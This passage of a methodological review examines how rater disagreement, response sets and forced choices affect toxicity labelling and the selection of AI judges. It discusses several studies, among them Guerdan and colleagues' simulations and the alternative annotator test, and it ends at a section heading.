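A rater's answer may depend on how hard the item is, on the rater's habits, and on whether the rater was tired that day. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) adapt a model from psychology and survey research to estimate these influences separately. For rater i, item j and occasion t, they write the tendency to give the correct label as

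Y\*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ stands for the true answer, βⱼ for the item's difficulty, ρᵢ for the rater's lasting habits and σᵢⱼₜ for random variation on that occasion. A standard formula converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

This version assumes that each item has one true answer. To allow for raters who legitimately differ, Chew and colleagues replace μⱼ with

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

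where δᵢⱼ is the fit between rater and item, meaning the stable way in which this rater reads this particular item. For the amateur reply, the missing user's message would add to the item's difficulty. A rater who calls nearly everything toxic has a strong habit, and a misclick is noise. An electrician who dislikes condescension in general but thinks it appropriate when someone leaves out an earth wire would have an unusual δ for this reply.

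If each rater judges each reply only once, no calculation can separate settled views from moments of inattention, because a "no" is recorded the same way in either case.

Chew and colleagues applied the model to the VariErr data twice, with different definitions of error. They first compared each answer with a consensus label, the label whose explanations received the most approval. They then compared each answer with the rater's own later view, so that only explanations the rater had rejected counted as errors.

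| | Compared with the consensus | Compared with the rater's own later view |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between items (standard deviation) | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Variation between raters (standard deviation) | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Odds of error on ambiguous items, relative to other items | 9.05 | 0.68 |

Errors depended mostly on the item when judged against the consensus, but a great deal on the rater and hardly at all on the item when judged against the rater's own later view. A rater one standard deviation above average had about 3.3 times the average odds of rejecting an earlier explanation.

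Ambiguity also affected the two measures in opposite directions. A typical rater's chance of departing from the consensus rose from about 6 per cent on a clear item to 35 per cent on an ambiguous one, while the chance of later rejecting their own explanation fell from about 8 per cent to 6 per cent. Chew and colleagues infer that raters found their own answers to ambiguous items coherent even when others disagreed.

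The ninefold increase is partly a result of how Chew and colleagues define ambiguity. They call an item ambiguous if raters accepted more than one label for it, so some answers to it will almost inevitably differ from the consensus. They acknowledge that their measure comes from the annotations themselves and doesn't show that ambiguity causes errors. The 0.68 figure is more informative because the definition doesn't require people to stand by their answers to ambiguous items.

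A third calculation examined who approved whose explanations. Approval varied most between judges (variance 1.16), followed by items (0.94), particular pairs of writer and judge (0.23), and writers (0.02). Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual truths better than one shared truth, because lasting differences between people and pairs explain much of the variation.

That conclusion seems too strong. The largest figure shows that some judges were stricter than others, but they could differ in strictness and still read the items the same way. The variation between pairs is better evidence of shared interpretations, but it is only a quarter as large as the variation between items. It may also include raters' leniency towards their own explanations, since the 16 pairs include each rater judging their own work. All of these estimates rest on four raters. Chew and colleagues say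 their method gives evidence of real variation rather than proof, because two raters could also agree consistently if they used the same shortcut or had the same training.

The data also could not isolate variation between labelling occasions, because nobody labelled the items a second time. The two "trials" in the model are two definitions of an error, applied to the same answers.

A simpler calculation tries to split an AI judge's mistakes between the task and the model. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have two new people label a small sample with the same instructions as the judge. They assume that mistakes people also make come from the task. Suppose that, on a five-point toxicity scale, the judge is one point off on 30 per cent of replies and the people are one point off on 20 per cent. The share that they attribute to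 the task is

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.30) × 30% = 12%

which leaves 18 per cent for the judge. The formula uses only the two error rates, so it doesn't check whether the people and the judge made mistakes on the same replies. If both were off on 20 per cent, it would still blame the judge for half of its mistakes, although it did as well as the people.

### Asking the same rater twice

Evaluators can measure how much a rater's answers vary from one occasion to another by repeating the same items once the rater has had time to forget the first answers, but they rarely do. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 NLP publications and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. Over half of those were about machine translation, and many repeated the items within a single session, when raters may have remembered their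 answers. Harvey and colleagues interviewed one researcher who called the check "low-hanging fruit" and another who had apparently never heard of it.

Abercrombie and colleagues had sixteen crowd workers label 50 items from each of four tasks, then label the same items again two weeks later. Earlier raters had disagreed on all of these items.

| Task | Two different raters agree | The same rater agrees two weeks later |
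|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Positive, negative or neutral sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Natural language inference | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |

On average, raters contradicted their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time. Individual raters' consistency ranged only from 67.5 to 81.5 per cent, so a few careless raters cannot explain the contradictions.

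The gap between the two columns reflects stable differences between raters. If there were none, and every rater answered a contested item at random with the same probabilities, people would agree with themselves no more often than with another rater. On offensive language, two raters gave different answers 31.7 per cent of the time, and one rater asked twice gave different answers 25.6 per cent of the time. Raters' own inconsistency could therefore account for about four-fifths of the disagreement between them. For natural language inference, it could account for about two-thirds, so stable differences could explain a larger share.

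That is a problem for anyone who reads a split vote as a record of people's values. If the workers' behaviour is typical, many of the ten raters might change their answers about the amateur reply in a fortnight, even if the total stayed near six to four. However, the study was small, and raters are probably less consistent on its contested items than they would be on a whole test set.

A rater who considers both answers reasonable may choose "yes" one week and "no" the next without being careless either time. If the rater had to pick one answer each time, we can't tell from the two labels alone whether the change was a mistake.

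Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to identify the cause of disagreement by combining raters' agreement with themselves and their agreement with each other. If raters are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other, the item is probably subjective. If they are inconsistent and disagree, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters' work was poor. To test this, two researchers classified the contested items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and settled their disagreements by discussion with a third. The classifications had no significant relationship with the two kinds of agreement.

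The test was weak because the two researchers had low agreement on the classifications. Before discussion, their kappa was 0.26 on offensive language and ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks. The idea may still be sound, but the result is a reason for caution about having experts examine contested items and say why people disagreed. Harvey and colleagues recommend the same comparison for telling ambiguity from subjectivity, so their advice relies on a theory that this experiment failed to confirm.

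Even an expert can label the same text inconsistently. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, three times, weeks or months apart. The expert placed the boundaries in similar places (kappa 0.47 to 0.73) but often changed the labels (0.17 to 0.29), despite having invented the labelling scheme. The scheme named seven roles, such as "exchange" and "negotiation", but did not define them. With one reader and three attempts per text, the study only illustrates how a person's use of their own categories can change.

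Having all ten raters judge 40 of the 200 chatbot replies again would add only 400 ratings to the original 2,000. The best interval between the first and second ratings is less clear. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which consistency fell as the interval grew, so a repeat after two months would not be comparable with a repeat after two days.

### Testing the written criteria

Unstable answers may also come from the annotation scheme. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) describe a way to test a scheme before anyone uses it to produce gold labels. They worked with a consulting firm that wanted to sort sentences from sales documents by the reason each gives for buying something. Each sentence had to receive exactly one of four labels: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand, obligation and safety, or no reason.

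Experts kept disagreeing about the categories. For example, a sentence about adding police officers in a city could be about safety, residents' well-being, or the tourists and revenue that a safer city attracts. The experts therefore agreed to count only benefits that a sentence states explicitly, and tied each of the three persuasive categories to three yes/no questions. Five language models then answered all nine questions about 4,699 sentences.

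To test for unstable criteria, Rair and colleagues check how the five models' votes split on each sentence. They leave out sentences on which every model answered "no", because otherwise a criterion that rarely applies would look stable. When asked whether a sentence suggests good quality, the models were unanimous on 45 per cent of the remaining sentences and split three to two, in either direction, on 23 per cent. When asked whether a sentence presents an action as mandatory, they were unanimous on only 20 per cent and split three to two on 38 per cent. Rair and colleagues think this criterion leaves open whether "mandatory" means required by law, by contract or by practical need.

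The other test is for overlapping categories. Of the 1,951 sentences that met at least one criterion, 870 (44.6 per cent) met criteria from two or more categories. For example, a sentence describing a product as ten times faster and intuitive belongs under both performance and user experience. The scheme has no rule for choosing between categories, so two raters could agree on every criterion and still choose different categories. Neither would have made a mistake, and they might have the same values.

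The 44.6 per cent includes some ordinary disagreement, because a category counted even if only one model assigned it. If one model labelled a sentence only as performance and another labelled it only as user experience, the sentence counted as an overlap although neither model had assigned both categories. When Rair and colleagues required three votes out of five for each category, the figure was 36.4 per cent. Any two groups of three among five models share at least one member, so at least one model assigned both categories to each of those sentences. More than a third of the sentences therefore had a real overlap, at least as labelled by language models.

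As a check on the models, five procurement experts assigned one category to each of 389 sentences. Their agreement was low (kappa of about 0.28), although they had helped to define the categories. The table covers the sentences that met at least one criterion.

| Pair of categories | Experts split between them | Models found both |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and user experience | 37.5% | 83.8% |
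| Performance and obligation | 16.5% | 44.4% |
| User experience and obligation | 14.9% | 50.7% |

The models' answers correctly indicated which boundary between categories the experts found hardest. They ranked the other two pairs of categories in the opposite order from the experts, but the experts' rates for those pairs are too close for the order to mean much. Each expert also labelled 62 sentences twice and chose the same category both times for 71 to 90 per cent of them. The experts changed their answers mostly where categories overlapped.

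The tests show where a scheme causes trouble but not how to fix it. The firm could define "mandatory" more narrowly, add a rule that performance takes priority over user experience, or let a sentence have two labels. Rair and colleagues leave that choice to the scheme's owner, because the right fix depends on what the labels are for. The firm may even want to leave some room for interpretation if it wants to know how buyers with different priorities read its documents.

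Evaluators could test the toxicity question in the same way by asking whether the amateur reply insults the user, whether it talks down to them, and whether it would drive them away. If nearly everyone agrees that it talks down to the user but half doubt that it would drive anyone away, the evaluators would have to decide whether condescension counts as toxic when the user stays, because a better definition of condescension wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

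### Causes that still look alike

Missing context is the easiest cause of disagreement to identify. The evaluators could show the user's message to half of the raters and check whether those raters then agree. Harvey and colleagues suggest giving raters an option to mark items that nobody could label, which would distinguish missing information from unclear instructions if raters use it as intended.

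A careless rater is hard to distinguish from an undecided one, since both may change their answers. Evaluators could ask raters to label each item twice, explain each answer, and then review their explanations. A rater who changes from "yes" to "no" but still accepts both explanations probably finds the reply ambiguous, while one who rejects the first explanation probably made a mistake. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had raters review their reasons but not relabel the items, and Abercrombie and colleagues had crowd workers label the items twice but not give reasons.

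Disagreement is hardest to explain when a rater gives the same answer every time and stands by it, because a consistent "no" could reflect a misread rule or a tolerance for condescension. Evaluators could ask each rater two questions that Röttger and colleagues put to separate groups: whether the reply breaks the written rules, and whether the rater personally objects to it. A rater who says the reply breaks the rules but doesn't mind it has understood the instructions and holds a different view. A rater who answers "no" to both questions may still have misread the rules.

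None of these checks can detect a misunderstanding that all ten raters share. For that, evaluators need evidence from outside the labels. Goyal and colleagues define toxicity in terms of driving people away, so evaluators could check whether users who received replies labelled "toxic" left the conversation more often than other users.

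## Whether richer labels change which systems and judges look best

When evaluators compare two chatbots, the same one often wins however they count the raters' votes. In that case, evaluators who only want to pick the better chatbot may not care why raters disagree. But the winner can change when the two are close and one of them gets more split votes.

Suppose a second chatbot also produces 200 replies, and raters call 24 of them toxic, each by at least nine votes to one. By majority vote, the second chatbot looks better, with a toxicity rate of 12 per cent against the first one's 15. If the evaluators require seven votes out of ten, the first chatbot's rate falls to 9 per cent while the second's stays at 12, so the first looks better. Evaluators who had only the gold labels would not see this reversal.

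Guerdan and colleagues argue that even ten separate answers can hide a reversal in the rankings if each rater had to choose only one option. They focus mainly on how evaluators choose AI judges, but the problem starts with the human ratings.

### Two groups behind one vote

Two hypothetical large groups of raters judge the amateur reply. In group A, every rater accepts only one answer. In group B, most raters accept both answers and pick one at random when they have to choose.

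| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "yes" | 60% | 20% |
| Accept only "no" | 40% | 0% |
| Accept both | 0% | 80% |
| Answer "yes" when forced to choose | 60% | 60% |
| Accept "yes" at all | 60% | 100% |

Both groups produce the same six-to-four vote. Suppose a content filter blocks any reply that at least 70 per cent of raters could reasonably call toxic. It should allow the reply if group A rated it and block it if group B did, but its operator can't tell from the forced choices which group rated the reply.

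Guerdan and colleagues describe this with a simple model. For a yes-or-no question, let *a* be the share of raters who accept only "yes" and *c* the share who accept both. Let *f* be the chance that a rater who accepts both says "yes" when forced to choose. Then

share who answer "yes" = a + f × c

share who accept "yes" = a + c

Evaluators can learn only the first of these from the vote. Even if they knew that raters toss a fair coin, a 60 per cent vote would fit any value of *c* from 0 to 80 per cent, so the share who accept "yes" could be anywhere from 60 to 100 per cent.

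The model works the same way for questions with more options, but with longer lists. Guerdan and colleagues prove that evaluators can recover the shares of each response set from forced choices if and only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every possible response set has its own answer option. In the proof, each option supplies one equation and each response set is one unknown. A yes-or-no question has two options but three response sets ("yes", "no" and both), so it supplies too few equations.

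A "maybe" option supplies the missing equation if the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Group A would then split 60 to 40 with no "maybe" votes, and group B would give 20 per cent "yes" and 80 per cent "maybe". This is practical only for short scales, because a five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, which is too many options for a form.

The theorem assumes that raters make no mistakes, and that all raters with the same response set choose between its options with the same probabilities. Real raters will break both assumptions, but this only makes response sets harder to recover from forced choices. The theorem also states that a "maybe" option solves the problem, but that result depends on raters using the option as instructed.

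### How a judge with the right views can lose

An AI judge may also find both answers reasonable, and it may choose between them differently from people. Guerdan and colleagues construct an example with two judges, and the table below applies it to the toxicity question. The judges' percentages are shares of repeated runs.

| | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only "toxic" | 40% | 0% | 40% |
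| Accept only "not toxic" | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Accept both | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Choice when both seem reasonable | Not toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| Answer "toxic" when forced to choose | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Accept "toxic" at all | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Accept "not toxic" at all | 60% | 100% | 60% |

Judge 1 matches the human vote exactly and Judge 2 misses it by ten points, so an evaluator with only forced choices would pick Judge 1. But Judge 2 has the same response sets as people, while Judge 1 always considers "not toxic" a reasonable answer. (Guerdan and colleagues print 60 per cent for Judge 1's last figure. Their own shares add up to 100, which makes their case stronger.)

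They also prove, more generally, that two ways of scoring judges are guaranteed to rank them in the same order only if a better score on one always means a better score on the other. Agreement on forced choices and agreement on response sets aren't related in this way, so there will always be some pair of judges that they rank in opposite orders. The proof doesn't show how often evaluators will meet such a pair.

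### Eight judges on eleven tasks

Guerdan and colleagues tested this on eleven rating tasks from existing datasets. Raters had judged whether comments were toxic, whether one sentence followed from another, whether summaries were fluent or accurate, and whether a chatbot's reply made sense. Each item had between 3 and 100 human ratings. Eight language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small, served as judges. The researchers sampled each model ten times per item, with one prompt that asked for the best option and another that asked for every option that could reasonably apply.

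That gave them real response sets for the judges, but the human datasets contained only forced choices, so they simulated the human response sets. They assumed that some fraction of the people who gave the negative answer, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one, and repeated the analysis for different fractions. For the amateur reply, a fraction of 0.3 would raise the share who accept "toxic" from 60 per cent to 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 72 per cent, just enough for the filter to block it.

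They took the range of fractions from the judges, whose estimates varied a lot. On the fluency of summaries, the estimates ran from 0.1 to 0.53. So the judges handled uncertain cases differently from one another, and they can't all have handled them as people do.

The researchers then selected the best judge according to each of several agreement measures. They checked how well each selected judge filtered items, which meant blocking the same ones that people would, and how well it estimated how common a property is, such as toxicity in a chatbot's responses.

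On toxicity, the usual method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first among eight judges and Mistral Small seventh. Mistral Small came first when the judges were compared with the simulated response sets, and Claude was 30 per cent worse at matching people's filtering decisions. On the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo did best on a measure based on vote shares, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. The researchers assumed no hidden uncertainty in people's labels for that comparison, so uncertainty in the judges' labels was enough to produce the wrong choice.

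Reversals were common, but on one of the sentence tasks the judge with the highest Cohen's kappa was also the best one for the estimation job.

Choosing judges with measures that compare only majority answers, like kappa, led to worse choices on average, even when few of the simulated people had hidden doubts. The best measure based on shares of the vote was KL divergence, a relative of cross-entropy that is zero for a perfect match. It did nearly as well as comparing response sets until the fraction of hidden doubts reached about 0.2 to 0.3. This gives some support for keeping every rater's answer, since evaluators can't calculate KL divergence from gold labels. However, KL divergence gives different results depending on whether the calculation starts from the human shares or the judge's. The paper's main text recommends one direction, but a figure caption in the appendix reports that the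 other works better.

### What the 30 per cent figure depends on

The 30 per cent is the worst case, and it comes from comments that the researchers selected for low agreement. A badly chosen judge would probably do less harm to a filter that handles mostly obvious insults and harmless small talk.

The main limitation is that nobody asked the human raters which answers they considered reasonable. The simulation assumes that some people who said "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", but never the reverse. It also assumes that this fraction is the same for every item in a task. This implausibly makes someone who calls a cheerful birthday greeting "not toxic" as likely to have accepted "toxic" as someone who hesitated over the amateur reply. If raters' hidden doubts are concentrated on items with close votes, the true damage could be larger or smaller than in the simulation, depending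 on how many items lie near the filter's cut-off.

The appendix also records the simulated doubts oddly, assigning the doubters to response sets that contain only the positive answer even though they had just chosen the negative one. This doesn't affect the filtering results, which depend only on how many people accept the positive answer, but it might affect the agreement scores.

All eight models are out of date, so it no longer matters which of them won, but the mechanism might still hold. To help isolate it, Guerdan and colleagues ran a second set of simulations with 50 artificial judges that settled doubts either in the same direction as people or in the opposite one. Every agreement measure chose similarly good judges when the directions matched, but measures based on majority answers chose poor ones when they differed. Adding an option for every response set also removed the problem,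 and one rating per item then worked as well as three ratings without the extra options.

An evaluator could check whether this affects a current judge by giving people and the judge the same two prompts. If both tend to choose "not toxic" when they find either answer reasonable, forced choices will probably identify the right judge.

### Repairing labels that already exist

Most evaluators already have thousands of forced choices and won't collect them all again. Guerdan and colleagues suggest a cheaper repair:

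1. Take a small sample of items and ask raters for both a forced choice and a response set.
2. For each forced choice, calculate how often raters also accepted another option.
3. Use those rates to estimate response sets for all the other items.
4. Choose the judge whose own response sets come closest to the estimates, measured by the average squared difference between the shares that accept each option.

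According to the main text, judges chosen using the repair with 100 such pairs of ratings were almost as good as those chosen with full knowledge of the simulated response sets. In the appendix, the number of pairs is 200, one for each item in a task.

The repair assumes that the rate of hidden doubts is the same for every item. The researchers built that assumption into their simulated raters, so the test favored the repair. With real people, evaluators would probably have to estimate separate rates for close and lopsided votes, which would require more pairs.

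Estimates from a hundred pairs are also fairly uncertain. If 40 of the 100 raters answer "no" and 12 of those also accept "yes", the estimated share of "no" raters who accept both is 30 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. For the amateur reply, the estimated share of raters who accept "toxic" would then be 72 per cent. Even if the original 60 per cent were exact, the plausible range would run from 66 to 78 per cent, which includes the filter's 70 per cent cut-off. The repair is likely to be more useful for choosing a judge, where errors on individual replies partly cancel out, than for deciding about one reply.

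### Rankings when the raters change

Response sets change what raters record, but evaluators can also keep forced choices and combine them differently. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes rankings of AI systems more dependable. Its method works like Dawid and Skene's, but keeps the probability of each label instead of choosing the most probable one. An answer with a 30 per cent chance of being correct and a 50 per cent chance of being partly correct, which is worth half a point, earns 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 points. Dawid and Skene's method would label it "partly correct" and give it 0.5.

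Bonagiri and colleagues repeatedly drew subsets of the raters, ranked the systems with each subset and measured how much the ranks changed. The table shows the average standard deviation of a system's rank, so lower numbers mean steadier rankings.

| Dataset | Systems | Raters | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 65 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
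| ConvAbuse (abuse in chatbot conversations) | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 169 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (summaries of medical evidence) | 6 | 2 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

The MT-Bench ranking was about a quarter steadier with partial credit than with majority voting. Raters were unanimous on only 17 per cent of the answers, so there was plenty of disagreement for partial credit to record. But the researchers seem to have drawn only about ten subsets per setting, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

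With all the raters included, the three methods ranked the six MT-Bench models in the same order. Partial credit raised one model's score from 0.478 to 0.622, but that model still came fourth. On ConvAbuse and QAGS the rankings didn't change, which isn't surprising with only two systems and a large gap between them. On the summaries of medical evidence, five of the six systems changed rank, but each had only four to eight summaries and the same two raters, so that result is weak evidence about any of the methods.

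In Bonagiri and colleagues' simulations, majority voting still had a ranking accuracy of 98.8 per cent when 40 per cent of the artificial raters were adversarial, compared with 99.8 per cent for partial credit. The two methods differed more in the scores themselves. Majority votes may therefore be enough for finding the best chatbot, but they may not be enough for publishing a toxicity rate.

How ties were counted affected only the top two places in the MT-Bench ranking. Bonagiri and colleagues had to convert wins, ties and losses into correct, partly correct and incorrect, and they tried six conversions. GPT-4 narrowly beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in five of them and narrowly lost in the sixth, which counted ties as wins. The third to sixth places never changed.

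A stable ranking can still be unfair. Like Dawid and Skene's algorithm, the method assumes that each item has one true answer, so it would give the four raters who tolerate condescension about as little weight as majority voting does. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their method could obscure real minority views if evaluators apply it where its assumptions fail.

### Weak systems on contested X-rays

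Disagreement can also make a poor system look as good as an expert. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a coin toss. If 60 per cent of experts give the majority answer on an item, another such expert will match that answer about 60 per cent of the time, and a coin toss will match it 50 per cent of the time. On a test made up entirely of such items, a careful rater would score only about ten points higher than someone tossing a coin. On items where 90 per cent of experts agree, the gap is about 40 points.

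Some of the same researchers had found in 2024 that agreement with majority labels can be misleading when people are uncertain. They proposed using Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the share of votes each label receives instead. Guerdan and colleagues agree about the problem but object that those votes still come from forced choices, where raters must pick one label. Elangovan and colleagues also cite a dermatology study by Stutz and others, which found that ignoring uncertainty about the correct diagnosis makes models look better than they are.

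In their main test, Elangovan and colleagues used 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert. Five radiologists had labelled each one, and their majority answer counted as correct. The researchers compared recent AI models with three other radiologists, separately for findings on which three, four or all five of the original radiologists agreed. The table shows results for Gemini 3. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that were flagged.

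| Finding | Radiologists who agreed | X-rays | F1: Gemini 3 | F1: other radiologists | Accuracy: Gemini 3 | Accuracy: other radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 3 of 5 | 142 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 63% | 66% |
| | 4 of 5 | 196 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 72% | 79% |
| | 5 of 5 | 162 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 91% | 98% |
| | All | 500 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 75% | 81% |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 62% | 67% |
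| | 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 77% | 90% |
| | 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 72% | 98% |
| | All | 500 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 72% | 93% |

Gemini 3 looks about as good as a radiologist at detecting enlarged hearts when judged by overall F1 scores (0.66 and 0.68), but on the unanimous X-rays its F1 score is half theirs. Elangovan and colleagues treat this as a clear example of the illusion. However, only six of those 162 X-rays (3.7 per cent) showed an enlarged heart, so a few missed cases or false positives change F1 a great deal. The gap in accuracy on the unanimous X-rays was seven points, the same as on those where four of five radiologists agreed.

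The results for support devices are much more reliable. Gemini 3 was 5 points less accurate than the radiologists on the most contested X-rays and 26 points less accurate on the unanimous ones. But the overall figures, 72 per cent for the model and 93 per cent for the radiologists, had already shown that the model was worse, so splitting the results made the gap clearer but didn't change the ranking.

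Rankings of the models themselves were less robust. The older Gemini 2.5 appeared to do slightly better than Gemini 3 on findings with a three-to-two split, but Gemini 3 did better on unanimous findings. A newer model could therefore look worse than an older one just because a benchmark contains mostly close votes.

Individual experts score 60 per cent on items with 60 per cent agreement because each gives a personal opinion, but a system that had learned to predict the most popular answer could score much higher. Elangovan and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that any classifier should be expected to score about 60 per cent on such items. Their formula doesn't distinguish between an AI model that beats doctors on contested cases by luck and one that does so because it is good at predicting what a group of doctors would say.

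Their analysis of about 200,000 mammography results has a different weakness. No independent doctor had rated the images, so they simulated one by drawing at random from the same labels that determined the correct answer. When the original doctors agreed, the simulated doctor was always right, which partly explains the AI model's large deficit on those cases.

Evaluators can sort items by agreement only if several experts have rated them. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) counted the experts in 49 studies of medical AI judges. Thirteen studies used none, and the median was three. Three experts can all agree by chance, even on a contested item. If 70 per cent of all experts would say "yes" to an item, three chosen at random will give the same answer 37 per cent of the time, and the evaluators would wrongly classify the item as clear.

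### Letting an AI judge take a person's place

An evaluator might ask whether any AI judge is good enough to replace a human rater, rather than which judge is best. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It sets aside each human rater in turn and compares how well that person and the AI judge agree with the remaining raters. The test allows the judge to do slightly worse than the person, within a margin the evaluators choose beforehand. The test is fairer than measuring the judge against the majority vote alone, because individual people don't match the majority perfectly either.

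The test requires the same people to rate every item, which is unusual on crowdsourcing platforms and difficult where experts are scarce. Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, describe the shortage in old programming languages like COBOL, where few people can still rate the code. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, a team that includes the inventors of the original test, removed the requirement. Their version works as follows:

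1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats.
2. For each item, draw at least three of its human answers.
3. Make a second panel by replacing one of those answers with the AI judge's.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panels and for the mixed ones.
5. Repeat many times. The judge passes if the mixed panels stay within the permitted loss of agreement in at least 95 per cent of the repetitions.

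With panels of the standard size, the mixed panel's alpha has to fall short of the human alpha by less than a tenth of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the human alpha. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.56. On a clearer task with a human alpha of 0.90, it would have to stay above 0.89.

Omar and colleagues applied this to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Eleven of the datasets did not meet the original test's requirement. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35 per cent) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47 per cent) when each judge used the best of five prompts. The second figure is somewhat inflated because each judge had several chances. About 100 items were often enough to decide whether a judge passed, and the result depended mainly on the task.

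Judges do better on both tests when they share the raters' common opinion. In many of the cases where a judge passed, it also raised agreement. Higher agreement is an improvement if the raters disagreed out of carelessness, but a judge that always sided with the six raters who called the amateur reply toxic would raise agreement too. Omar and colleagues recognise that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters. They suggest running the test separately within each group, which requires the dataset to record each rater's group.

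Neither test is designed to show whether a judge shares people's response sets when the ratings are forced choices. Judge 2 in the earlier example had the same response sets as people, but it could lose marks for choosing a different option from the same set. The answer scale can also affect agreement. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three grading scales on six benchmarks and found that people and AI judges agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5. Evaluators should therefore use the same scale when they compare judges.

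High agreement can also hide poor performance on the few items that matter most. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested AI judges as checkers of BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is supposed to be acceptable English. The AI judges matched the majority of a separate group of people on 93.7 to 95.3 per cent of the pairs, compared with 93.4 per cent for a panel of five people. But about one pair in twenty belonged to a category that the checkers were supposed to flag, and the AI judges found only 9 to 20 per cent of those, while a single person found 47 per cent. Six of the seven AI judges had a lower F1 score than a single person for finding these pairs, even though the AI judges ranked above the five-person panel on agreement.

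## Whether AI judges can report ambiguity and contradiction reliably

AI judges now do much of the rating in AI evaluations, often because there is too much for people to rate. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studies how models respond when users disagree with them. The researchers considered manual labelling infeasible at the study's scale, so an AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled every response, and an expert labelled a sample of 320 as a check. If only the expert could mark responses as ambiguous, the record could show ambiguity in at most those 320.

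On one label, the judge matched the expert about as well as a second expert did (kappa 0.52 and 0.54). Those figures cover only the judge's choice of label, so they don't show whether it could have picked out the responses that people find hard to label.

A language model will fill in almost any form, including one with response sets and reason codes. Evaluators therefore have to check whether "both answers are reasonable" means the same thing when an AI judge selects it as when a person does.

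### Asking a judge to verify, then to refute

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) turned Belnap's four values into a procedure for AI judges. They gave the judge a question and a proposed answer and asked it, in separate prompts, whether it could verify the answer and whether it could refute it. They ran each prompt three times and took the majority result.

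The test used 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks. GPQA has expert-written questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and SimpleQA has short factual questions on subjects from history to video games. Half of the proposed answers were correct. The judges were three larger models (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three smaller ones from the same companies. Each judge was given three styles of prompt. For comparison, the same models answered a single true-or-false question about each pair.

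| | GPQA, larger models | GPQA, smaller models | SimpleQA, larger models | SimpleQA, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified only | 21.1% | 19.2% | 22.8% | 23.3% |
| Refuted only | 37.8% | 31.2% | 35.7% | 26.6% |
| Both | 30.1% | 29.9% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Neither | 11.0% | 19.7% | 10.6% | 20.0% |
| F1, definite verdicts only | 0.699 | 0.608 | 0.736 | 0.624 |
| F1, single true-or-false question | 0.633 | 0.559 | 0.657 | 0.570 |

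With the larger models on GPQA, F1 rose from 0.633 to 0.699, but the judges gave a definite verdict on only 59 per cent of the pairs. Allen and colleagues say the method takes roughly twice the time and twice the text of a single question, but they measured nearly three times the time, 37 seconds against 12. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) later published a longer journal version under the same title, with these results unchanged.

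The F1 score for the single question covers every pair, while the score for the two prompts leaves out the 41 per cent on which the judge gave no definite verdict. A judge that skipped the items on which it was least confident might have improved just as much, but the researchers don't report that comparison. Skipping items also didn't always help. GPT-4o Mini scored lower on GPQA with the two prompts than with the single question, whichever prompt style it received.

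### What "both" means when the answer is known

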